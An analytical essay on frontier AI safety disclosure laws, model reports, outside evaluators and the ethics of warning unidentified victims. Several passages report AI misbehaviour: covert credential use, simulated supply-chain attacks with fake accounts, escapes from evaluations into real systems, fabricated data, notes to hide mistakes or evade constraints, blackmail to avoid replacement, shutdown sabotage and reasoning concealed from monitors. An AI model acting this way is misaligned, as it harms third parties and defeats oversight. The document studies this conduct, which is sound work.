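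Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models and gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays the main duties until 2028, when large developers must have a published framework and an annual audit.

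The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor receives everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. The audit report states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and explains the method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, with appropriate redactions, and a high-level summary of the findings.

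This amounts to third-party attestation required by law, and it partly closes the gap in California's redaction rule because someone outside the company compares the public documents with the originals. However, the auditor attests only to compliance. If a company carried out every assessment that its framework promises and published an accurate summary, the auditor would have no duty to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable or whether the tests were any good.

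Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule. Anonymised annual reports are due by 1 January 2029. Like New York, Illinois sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

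A federal standard could eventually replace some of these state requirements. In all three states, a developer may meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois lets developers comply with its whole act this way if the federal standard also requires comparable independent audits.

### A wider idea of risk in the European Union

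The EU's AI Act mostly requires developers to give information to regulators. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. It must include its safety test results in technical documentation, which it gives to the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. For models with "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These provisions do not require it to publish evaluation results.

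The duty to publish comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

Measure 10.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to publishing summarised versions of their framework and of the Model Report, the Code's term for the full document they give the AI Office, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The public version describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A company may remove material that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process.

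The condition in Measure 10.2 is the closest these texts come to a test of whether publication would do any good. California requires a large developer to publish its summaries at release whether or not they help anyone. A signatory to the Code first judges for itself whether the public needs the information, although the AI Office may disagree. The case for necessity seems fairly strong for a rate of harm among users, because readers can act on it. An ordinary reader can do less about a weapons-related result. A developer might then conclude that informing the AI Office is enough, but outside scientists could reply that the risk can't be assessed properly unless they see the result.

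Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk. The AI Act defines it by a model's reach and by its actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so small harms to a great many users could qualify if together they damage public health. However, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. A company might therefore argue that feeding users' delusions is not a systemic risk under the Act, because older, weaker chatbots do it too.

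Under the AI Act, one person's death or serious harm to one person's health can be a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The Code asks signatories to describe the resulting harm and the victim or "affected group", so a company can file a report without naming anyone. It also asks for patterns from monitoring after release that may be connected to the incident. These can include aggregate data on near misses, which is the kind of data that makes up a statistical risk result. But a near miss on its own does not trigger a report, and reports go to regulators under confidentiality rules, not to the public.

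The table lists the main duties. In the state rows, "standard grounds" means trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws.

| Information | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk summaries (California, New York, Illinois) | A large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Before or at deployment | Standard grounds, with a description and justification of the redaction |
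| Internal-use summaries (all three states) | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The designated state office or agency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Exempt from public records requests |
| Critical safety incidents (California) | An incident, usually with actual harm | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger to life is imminent | Exempt from records requests; anonymised totals from 2027 |
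| Critical safety incidents (New York) | Same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Exempt from records requests; anonymised totals from 2028 |
| Critical safety incidents (Illinois) | Same | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Exempt from records requests; anonymised totals by 2029 |
| Audit report (Illinois) | Annual audit of a large developer, from 2028 | The public, the agency and the Attorney General | 30 days after the developer receives it | Standard grounds |
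| Summarised framework and model report (EU Code, voluntary) | Publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The public | No fixed deadline in Measure 10.2 | Protection of safeguards and commercial information; exemption for similarly safe models |
| Test results (EU AI Act) | Request from the regulator | EU AI Office | On request | Confidentiality rules bind the regulator |
| Serious incidents (EU AI Act) | Death, serious harm to health or other listed harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Confidentiality rules bind the regulators |

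## What do developers and public institutes publish now, and who controls it?

The American state laws let developers largely decide what goes into a risk assessment, and the EU's code lets a company judge whether the public needs a summary. Most of what the public learns therefore depends on what companies choose to measure and how they describe it. Public institutes add their own results, but they often depend on developers for early access to models. Outside evaluators depend on that access even more, and in late 2026 they were still arguing with developers over who makes the final decisions about their reports.

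### What a model report contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the flagship model it released that September, quotes the definition of "Critical" cyber capability from the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level. Both conditions concern what the model can do, so OpenAI could announce that Astra had met the threshold without knowing of anyone it would be used against.

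The report consists mostly of rates. Many come from test conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly. The company warns, as it did with its October 2025 figures, that such error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

One exercise in the report comes closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each regenerate that turn while another language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

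The report describes four of the flagged cases. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. This example helps readers judge what grade 3 covers. However, the tasks came from inside OpenAI, whose engineers may well use the tool differently than customers do. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than Sol.

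OpenAI also published provisional pass marks for several biology tests. In one, a model has to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells. The pass mark was 0.75, and the best Astra result was 0.45. The company admits that the mark was hard to set and says it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. That is weak support for a number used to help judge how dangerous a model is, but at least outsiders can see the mark and dispute it.

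The report leaves out some details that could help an attacker. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a version of Astra with its refusals removed gave the first answer to earn full credit on a test of evading screening. The report includes the score and SecureBio's doubts that the plan would be practical, but not the plan itself. In another test, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI mentions the flaws without details and says it is reporting them to the software's maintainers. Nobody could list everyone who uses that software, but a few maintainers can protect all of them by issuing a fix.

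OpenAI also keeps revising the report. On 9 September, six days after publication, it expanded its discussion of limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Two weeks later it corrected scores on a health test that it had misconfigured. A change log records both revisions, which is good practice, but launch-day news coverage would have relied on the earlier version.

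Many people will read only the summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reduces the report to seven points. Five describe improvements or new protections. The other two are the Critical rating and the fact that Astra has become harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning.

Practice differs between companies and between releases. In May 2025, Sharon Goldman wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had released a 120-page model report just after launching Claude Opus 4. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after that model's release, and one governance expert called it "meager". OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a model report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. In May 2025 OpenAI also opened a web page for safety results. *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, in Tom's Guide, includes the company's explanation that model reports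 describe safety at launch, whereas the page lets it share results on an ongoing basis. A page like this could hold prevalence figures from live use, but the results OpenAI described came from the same evaluations as its model reports.

A company can also stop running a test. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers, placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the rest on safety. Yet it faulted Anthropic for running no human uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment, after running one for Claude 4. The next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), urged Meta to make the thresholds in its framework measurable. Without measurable thresholds, outsiders who see a published score can't tell whether the company should have added safeguards.

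### A rate with no affected party

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes evaluations of named models as well as research on testing methods. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity.

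OpenAI's model report describes the setup in general terms. AISI gave Astra a difficult security challenge in which previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. In the simulation, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval.

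The projects Astra attacked were fictional, so the test could not identify a victim. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but says the test's main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. To convert 29.2% into an expected number of attacks, you would need to know how often users put Astra in such a position and how often the missing safeguards would have stopped it.

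The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's report, published 25 days earlier, included a first set of AISI results. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Neither account explains how the 12% relates to the later 29.2%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the first figures, so it may have changed the scenarios or what it counted. News reports could cite any of these three rates for the same model.

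The comparison between models is probably more reliable than any of those levels, and it is unfavourable to OpenAI. The company's overview stated that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. That may hold in OpenAI's tests but not in AISI's, which give the model a nearly impossible task and what looks like an available way to exceed its scope. OpenAI's report summarized AISI's work without giving a supply-chain figure for Sol, so readers could not see that comparison until AISI published its own account.

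### A rate with advice attached

AISI's next large cyber result came with something for the public to do. On 1 December 2026, it published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while Sol always failed. The newer model's median run cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts its record at 12 successes in 12 attempts. (Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that about one time in 20.)

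AISI disclosed the weaknesses of the test. It had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and the network had no human defenders. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help human attackers. But it described the results as a minimum, because bigger budgets or better tools could improve them.

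The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British business networks could be vulnerable, though it cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline. The Centre didn't know which businesses were vulnerable, so it could not have written to them directly, but the advice was sensible for almost any business that read it.

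*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, states that AISI's findings reached the Prime Minister before publication, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks by then. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product customers use has stricter safeguards.

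AISI also publishes results that don't single out a company. Its first trends report, described in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, found that AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. That finding is more useful for planning a security budget than for choosing between two models.

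### Cases with no rate

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving during training or evaluation. According to Anews, one model found an exposed API key (a password for software) in a public repository, used it without authorization, and made up the requested data when it couldn't retrieve them. Another used its task summaries to tell later versions of itself to ignore normal constraints. In another case, models wrote themselves notes to conceal mistakes. Later runs often followed such notes, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

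Under the framework that OpenAI announced with the reports, an incident qualifies for disclosure even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern, whereas most incidents that developers must report under the state laws involve a death or an injury. OpenAI said that the six cases were an initial set and did not indicate how often its models behave this way.

Readers can learn from a case without a rate that something can happen and roughly how. For example, a company whose agents write their own summaries now knows to check those summaries for instructions to hide errors. AISI gave much the same reason for disclosing an incident of its own in August 2026, in which agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its investigation was still going on, but it said the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention".

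Readers can't use the six cases to compare OpenAI's models with anybody else's, or this year's models with last year's, because the six might be the only ones in a billion runs or a selection from thousands. A rate allows those comparisons but doesn't show what to look for. A volunteer who maintains open-source software would get little help from the 29.2% figure, but might get some from the detail about fake accounts disputing a security review. OpenAI supplied both kinds of information when it printed four examples beside its count of 34 flags, and the examples took up only a few paragraphs.

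SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German software wiki. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misbehaviour. The six reports followed 11 days later.

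Other incidents had identifiable victims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files.

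These were identified risks, so the developer could warn the operator privately. But a private warning doesn't help other government agencies with similar portals, which can't prepare for an intrusion they haven't heard about. The developer therefore has a reason to notify the victim at once and a separate reason to publish.

### Models with no published results

For many models, the public has neither rates nor cases. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results tied to a named model, so a general claim of safety training didn't qualify. It accepted many kinds of test, including toxicity and privacy tests.

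The count leaves out any tests whose results companies kept private. It gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship with millions of users, and it starts well before model reports on dangerous capabilities became common. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies, which have published reports for only some of their major launches. A second finding avoids most of these problems: no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

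CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has found high risks in Chinese models but anonymised most of the results, according to the ChinAI newsletter issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Models can be named without identifying any victims. From the anonymised results, a business choosing a supplier can learn only that some product on the market is risky.

Foreign institutes can fill part of this gap when the weights are open, because they can run the model without the developer's permission. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

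Outsiders can't do this for models that a company doesn't share. In November 2026, Axios reported on unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, the sources said some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also described tests in which the systems became difficult or, at times, impossible to control.

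The number of sources makes the story hard to dismiss, but IBTimes UK's account gives no rates or test records that an outsider could check. Some of the insiders also want new training to stop, which may affect which incidents they mention. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. California's emergency office may know more because it receives summaries of internal-use assessments, but it must keep them confidential.

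### Who has the last word on an outside evaluator's report

Independent evaluators could make published results easier to trust if they can say what they found. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

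However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who say that in negotiations as recently as 5 October, both companies sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted in talks with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract already in use that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

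Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

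When a company can only redact a report, the evaluator still controls the argument, and readers can at least learn that something is missing. But a right to approve the report lets the company influence everything in it, including how serious the conclusion sounds. Anthropic's exception for new firms therefore matters, because the first embedded evaluator it announced (one whose staff work inside the company) was Faculty, part of Accenture.

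An evaluator may also soften a report without being told to. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

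METR and Redwood also admitted that, while drafting, editing and redacting, they had kept in mind the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They may have been right that a harsher report would make the next company less willing to do so. But the admission is worrying, because readers of any such report now have to wonder how much its tone was shaped by hopes for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

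Ordinary courtesy can raise the same doubt. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular publishes the results of its own tests of the model and acknowledges OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security". OpenAI may well deserve the compliment, but an evaluator that wanted to test the next model would have reason to offer it anyway.

In September, evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter: independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed that month lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't say how it should work.

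The companies have a reasonable case for some confidentiality. Evaluators working inside a company may see its unreleased products and training methods, and could later take that knowledge to a competitor. Technology firms normally require contractors to keep such information secret for this reason. If developers couldn't protect it, they would probably share less with evaluators, and the public might learn less. A redacted report by someone who has read the full transcripts can be more useful than an unrestricted report by someone who has only used the product.

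This argument supports removing particular facts. It gives much less support for controlling conclusions or tone, and a success rate rarely reveals how a company built its model. The difficult cases arise when the same fact is commercially valuable and needed to judge the risk. Reuters' sources say these cases lead to arguments and redactions. A company hoping for a trillion-dollar stock market listing is badly placed to decide these cases alone, because investors may care about both the trade secret and the bad news.

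### The price of publishing first

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 shows what a company can expect when it publishes an alarming result. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. They designed the scenario so that the model had to choose between accepting shutdown and using manipulation, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair.

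In Fortune, Goldman described headlines that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Anthropic also faced anger on social media over another test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for apparent wrongdoing. Some critics said the results made them distrust both the model and the company, even though Anthropic had released the model with stricter safeguards than any of its predecessors.

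Goldman worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. That is plausible, but her examples of late and missing model reports date from March and April 2025, before the backlash, so it can't have caused them. They suggest that companies already had reasons to publish less.

A company that had never run the blackmail test would have avoided the headlines, even if its model behaved worse. At about the same time, the research firm Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. OpenAI did not control that announcement. But if outsiders rarely make such discoveries, a developer can avoid much of the criticism by not testing for such behavior.

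A developer that publishes loses trust and perhaps sales. If it stays silent, the harm falls mostly on users and bystanders. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing would cost a company $10 million and spare other people $100 million of harm. If the company expects lawsuits and damage to its reputation to make it pay for only 5% of that harm, silence costs it $5 million and is the cheaper choice. The share is likely to be especially small for a statistical risk, because people who can't tell that a model contributed to their injury are unlikely to sue its developer.

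Companies sometimes gain from openness. Michael Gerstenhaber, an Anthropic product lead, told Fortune that sharing safety standards puts pressure on other developers to improve. A frightening result can also advertise how powerful a model is, so publicizing it can look like self-promotion. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for a candid account of a misaligned internal model that it had taken offline. He wrote that the company kept the account off its official social media feed for fear of seeming to promote itself.

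If every large developer had to run the blackmail test and publish the result at launch, Anthropic's figure would have appeared beside its competitors', and no company could avoid attention by skipping the test.

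## Does the duty to publish weaken when nobody affected can be named?

If a developer can't privately warn the people its test result shows to be at risk, a public notice is the only warning they will get. The developer also has the least to lose by staying silent when nobody can tell whom its silence harmed. Some philosophers defend some version of the view that people owe less to victims they can't identify, and California's highest court has limited the legal duty to warn in much the same way. But their reasons mostly concern rescues that save one person and leave another worse off, or warnings that an agency would have to repeat thousands of times. A developer deciding whether to publish a test result usually faces neither problem.

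### Identified and statistical lives

Schelling (1968), in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. He thought so many people would mail coins for her that the post office would be overwhelmed. But he expected few people to cry or write a cheque if they heard that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate and preventable deaths would rise slightly.

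A victim can be identified without being named. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, gives the example of someone lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner. A passer-by knows whom to help without knowing who the person is.

Unidentified victims may already exist without anyone having found them, or it may not yet be settled who they will be. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found that this difference affects generosity even when donors learn nothing personal about the victim. People gave more to help a family that a charity had already selected from a list than to help one that it would select later from the same list. A ChatGPT user who typed delusional messages last week is like the selected family, because that person exists whether or not OpenAI can find them. The victim of a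 future biological attack is like the family still to be selected, except that there may never be an attack.

### Why identified people might come first

The most developed argument for giving priority to identifiable people comes from contractualism, a moral theory associated with T.M. Scanlon. It holds that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, and many small objections don't add up to a large one.

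Suppose a hospital can save one patient who is certain to die without treatment, or spend the same money removing a one-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million people. The patient can object that she will die if the hospital passes her over, while each of the million can object only to a tiny risk. If different people's objections can't be added together, the hospital should save the patient, even though about ten of the others will then die.

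On this reasoning, the strength of a person's objection depends on the risk they face when the decision is made. Philosophers call this the ex ante view. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends a version in which each step of a plan must be justifiable to everyone when someone takes it. He doesn't treat contractualism as the whole of morality, so other reasons, such as the number of deaths, may still count against its conclusion.

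Under Frick's requirement, releasing a chatbot may be justifiable to every user if each stands to benefit and runs only a small risk. But if the company later discovers that a particular user is in serious danger, it has to justify its next step to that user, who would have a strong objection if it did nothing. The requirement therefore supports an urgent duty to warn people the company can identify. It gives everyone else a weaker claim, though a weak claim may be enough when meeting it places little burden on the company.

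In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska supports a similar priority for a different reason. Zameska argues that only actual people can supply the reasons contractualism requires, so a standpoint that we know some real person occupies should take priority over one that may belong to nobody, even if the expected losses are equal.

That argument is a weaker excuse for silence than it may seem, because what matters here is whether the victims exist, and a company can know that without knowing their names. OpenAI can't name the users behind its estimate of 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it can be practically certain that many such people exist. Real people occupy their standpoint, so Zameska's reason for discounting a claim doesn't obviously apply to them. It applies better to an uplift trial, where the feared attack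 may never happen.

### Statistical victims become particular people

Francis objects that the ex ante view gives implausibly high priority to preventing identified harms over statistical ones. He argues that we should sometimes remove a small risk from many people rather than save a few people from certain harm of the same kind. In the hospital example, ten people die even if nobody can predict who they will be.

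In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen reports a related complaint that the ex ante view makes irrelevant information about personal identity morally significant. Suppose a developer has a sealed list of the users its model has endangered. Opening the list would let the developer contact them, which is a good reason to open it. But it wouldn't change how much danger they were in, and it would be odd if the developer owed them nothing until it looked.

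A rule that weakened the duty to publish when nobody affected can be named would also reward companies for not finding out who was affected. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that kept them from tracing harmful conversations to users. They did so to protect privacy, which is a respectable reason, but another company could choose the same tool to limit its duty to publish.

The alternative is to judge a decision by the harms that actually result (the ex post view), but this also runs into a problem with risky activities that benefit nearly everyone. If somebody is certain to die on the roads this year, that person seems to have a decisive objection to driving. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. On this approach, even users who come to no harm would have some claim to know about the risk they ran.

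*Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare, 2012) starts from cases where a wrong plainly has a victim, such as feeding you contaminated meat or ignoring your SOS. The meat example extends to many customers. A butcher learns that one packet in 1,000 is contaminated and goes on selling without warning anyone. At the time of sale, nobody can say who will fall ill. A week later, particular customers are in hospital. Each can reasonably say that the butcher wronged her, and he can't defend himself by saying he didn't know she would be the one to fall ill.

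It may be hard to say whom a notice would have saved. If only half the customers would have seen a warning sign in the window, no customer who fell ill can prove that she would have seen it. Similarly, a chatbot user who was harmed can't prove that her family would have read a published warning. This makes it difficult to award compensation, but it's a poor reason to withhold the warning.

Daniels thinks reasonable people can disagree about how much priority identified victims deserve over unidentified ones, and that this creates a problem for public policy. Disclosure policy can avoid much of the problem because it rarely has to choose between the two groups.

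### One notice can serve everyone

Money spent on the girl in Schelling's example can't also be spent on the hospitals, but a developer can publish a warning and still telephone the one hospital it knows to be in danger. Warning ten million people costs it little more than warning ten. The arguments for priority may give a company a reason to contact some people first, but not to leave everyone else unwarned.

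Hare (2016) argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* that we should do what is in everyone's expected interests, because it is fine to act in an individual's expected interests and dealing with a group may consist of many dealings with individuals. This principle suits the case better than the debate about rescue does.

The calculation for one user is short. Let *q* be the chance that a notice spares her a serious harm, *H* the size of that harm and *c* the cost to her of receiving the notice. The notice is in her interest if

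*q* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *q* is one in 100,000, that the harm is losing 40 years of life, and that the notice takes a minute to read. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so she gains an expected 210 minutes of life, roughly, for one minute of reading. If the same holds for each of ten million users, publication is in each user's interest, and about 100 people avoid the harm. The developer doesn't need to know which 100, or to add anybody's claims together.

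The condition can fail. A notice might frighten a reader away from a service that was helping her, which would make *c* much larger than a minute. When the risk is misuse, the notice might also help an attacker, and then publishing it doesn't have the best expected outcome for everybody. These harms depend on what the notice says and who reads it, not on whether the developer can name the potential victims.

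The case for publication can be stronger when the people affected can't be named. A developer that knows which hospital is using a faulty model can protect the patients by warning the hospital privately. If it doesn't know who is using the model, it can only warn them by publishing.

The best reply is that a warning nobody can act on may only cause alarm. A person who reads that a model slightly raises the odds of a biological attack can't avoid an attack without knowing who will carry it out, when or where. Those who can act, such as health agencies, could perhaps be told in confidence. Research on medical warnings gives some idea of how often public notices help or backfire. The reply is clearly weaker for AI results that readers can act on. Someone who reads that long chats can feed delusions can watch for signs of them in a relative. A business that reads about Zero Energy, the simulated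 network that GPT-6.2 Astra kept breaking into, can take its old systems offline.

Readers who can't protect themselves individually can still act together. In Schelling's Massachusetts example, no reader could have identified and saved a particular hospital patient, but voters could have passed the sales tax. They would have been unlikely to do so if the state had told only its hospital managers that deaths were rising. The worry about frightening readers who can't protect themselves is therefore a reason to publish advice along with a result, and perhaps to leave out frightening detail that serves no purpose. It justifies complete silence only if neither individuals nor voters could do anything useful with the information.

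### When the law requires a warning to a particular person

California's courts have had to decide whether a duty to warn needs an identifiable victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a case before the state's Supreme Court, Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, had told his psychologist that he would kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her.

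The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Psychiatrists objected that predictions of violence are more often wrong than right. The court answered that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

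Four years later, the same court declined to extend the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a juvenile offender into his mother's custody. According to the complaint, it knew he had said that he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. Within 24 hours of his release, he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The county had not warned the mother, the police or local parents. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn them, because such a duty depends on "a prior threat to a specific identifiable victim". It left open the possibility of a duty to a readily identifiable group that could be warned effectively.

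The AI disclosure laws lack this criterion. The majority adopted it for largely practical reasons. California had more than 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and warning the public about every released offender who had made a general threat would have produced so many warnings that people stopped noticing them. The majority added that most people already lock their doors and tell their children to beware of strangers, and that warnings would stigmatise offenders whom the state was trying to rehabilitate. It also quoted a calculation, similar to the rare-disease example, in which even an accurate test for future killers picks out mostly harmless people.

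Most of these reasons don't apply to a developer's published results. A large developer releases perhaps a few major models a year, not hundreds of thousands. Publishing a rate doesn't label any individual as dangerous, even if there are false alarms behind it, and a model has no rehabilitation that publication could harm. The concern about the number of warnings is more relevant, since readers may learn to ignore them if every launch comes with a dozen. The court was also deciding whether the county could be liable for damages, a narrower question than whether it should have told anyone.

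Justice Mathew Tobriner, who had written the opinion in *Tarasoff*, dissented. He argued that the duty of care remains even if a victim can't be identified in advance, though reasonable care may then require a different precaution. The county could have told the mother, who might then have watched her son and kept him away from small children. Tobriner cited *Tarasoff*'s example of a doctor who must warn a patient whose medication makes driving dangerous to others. He wrote that it would be absurd to limit that duty to motorists or pedestrians whom the doctor could identify beforehand.

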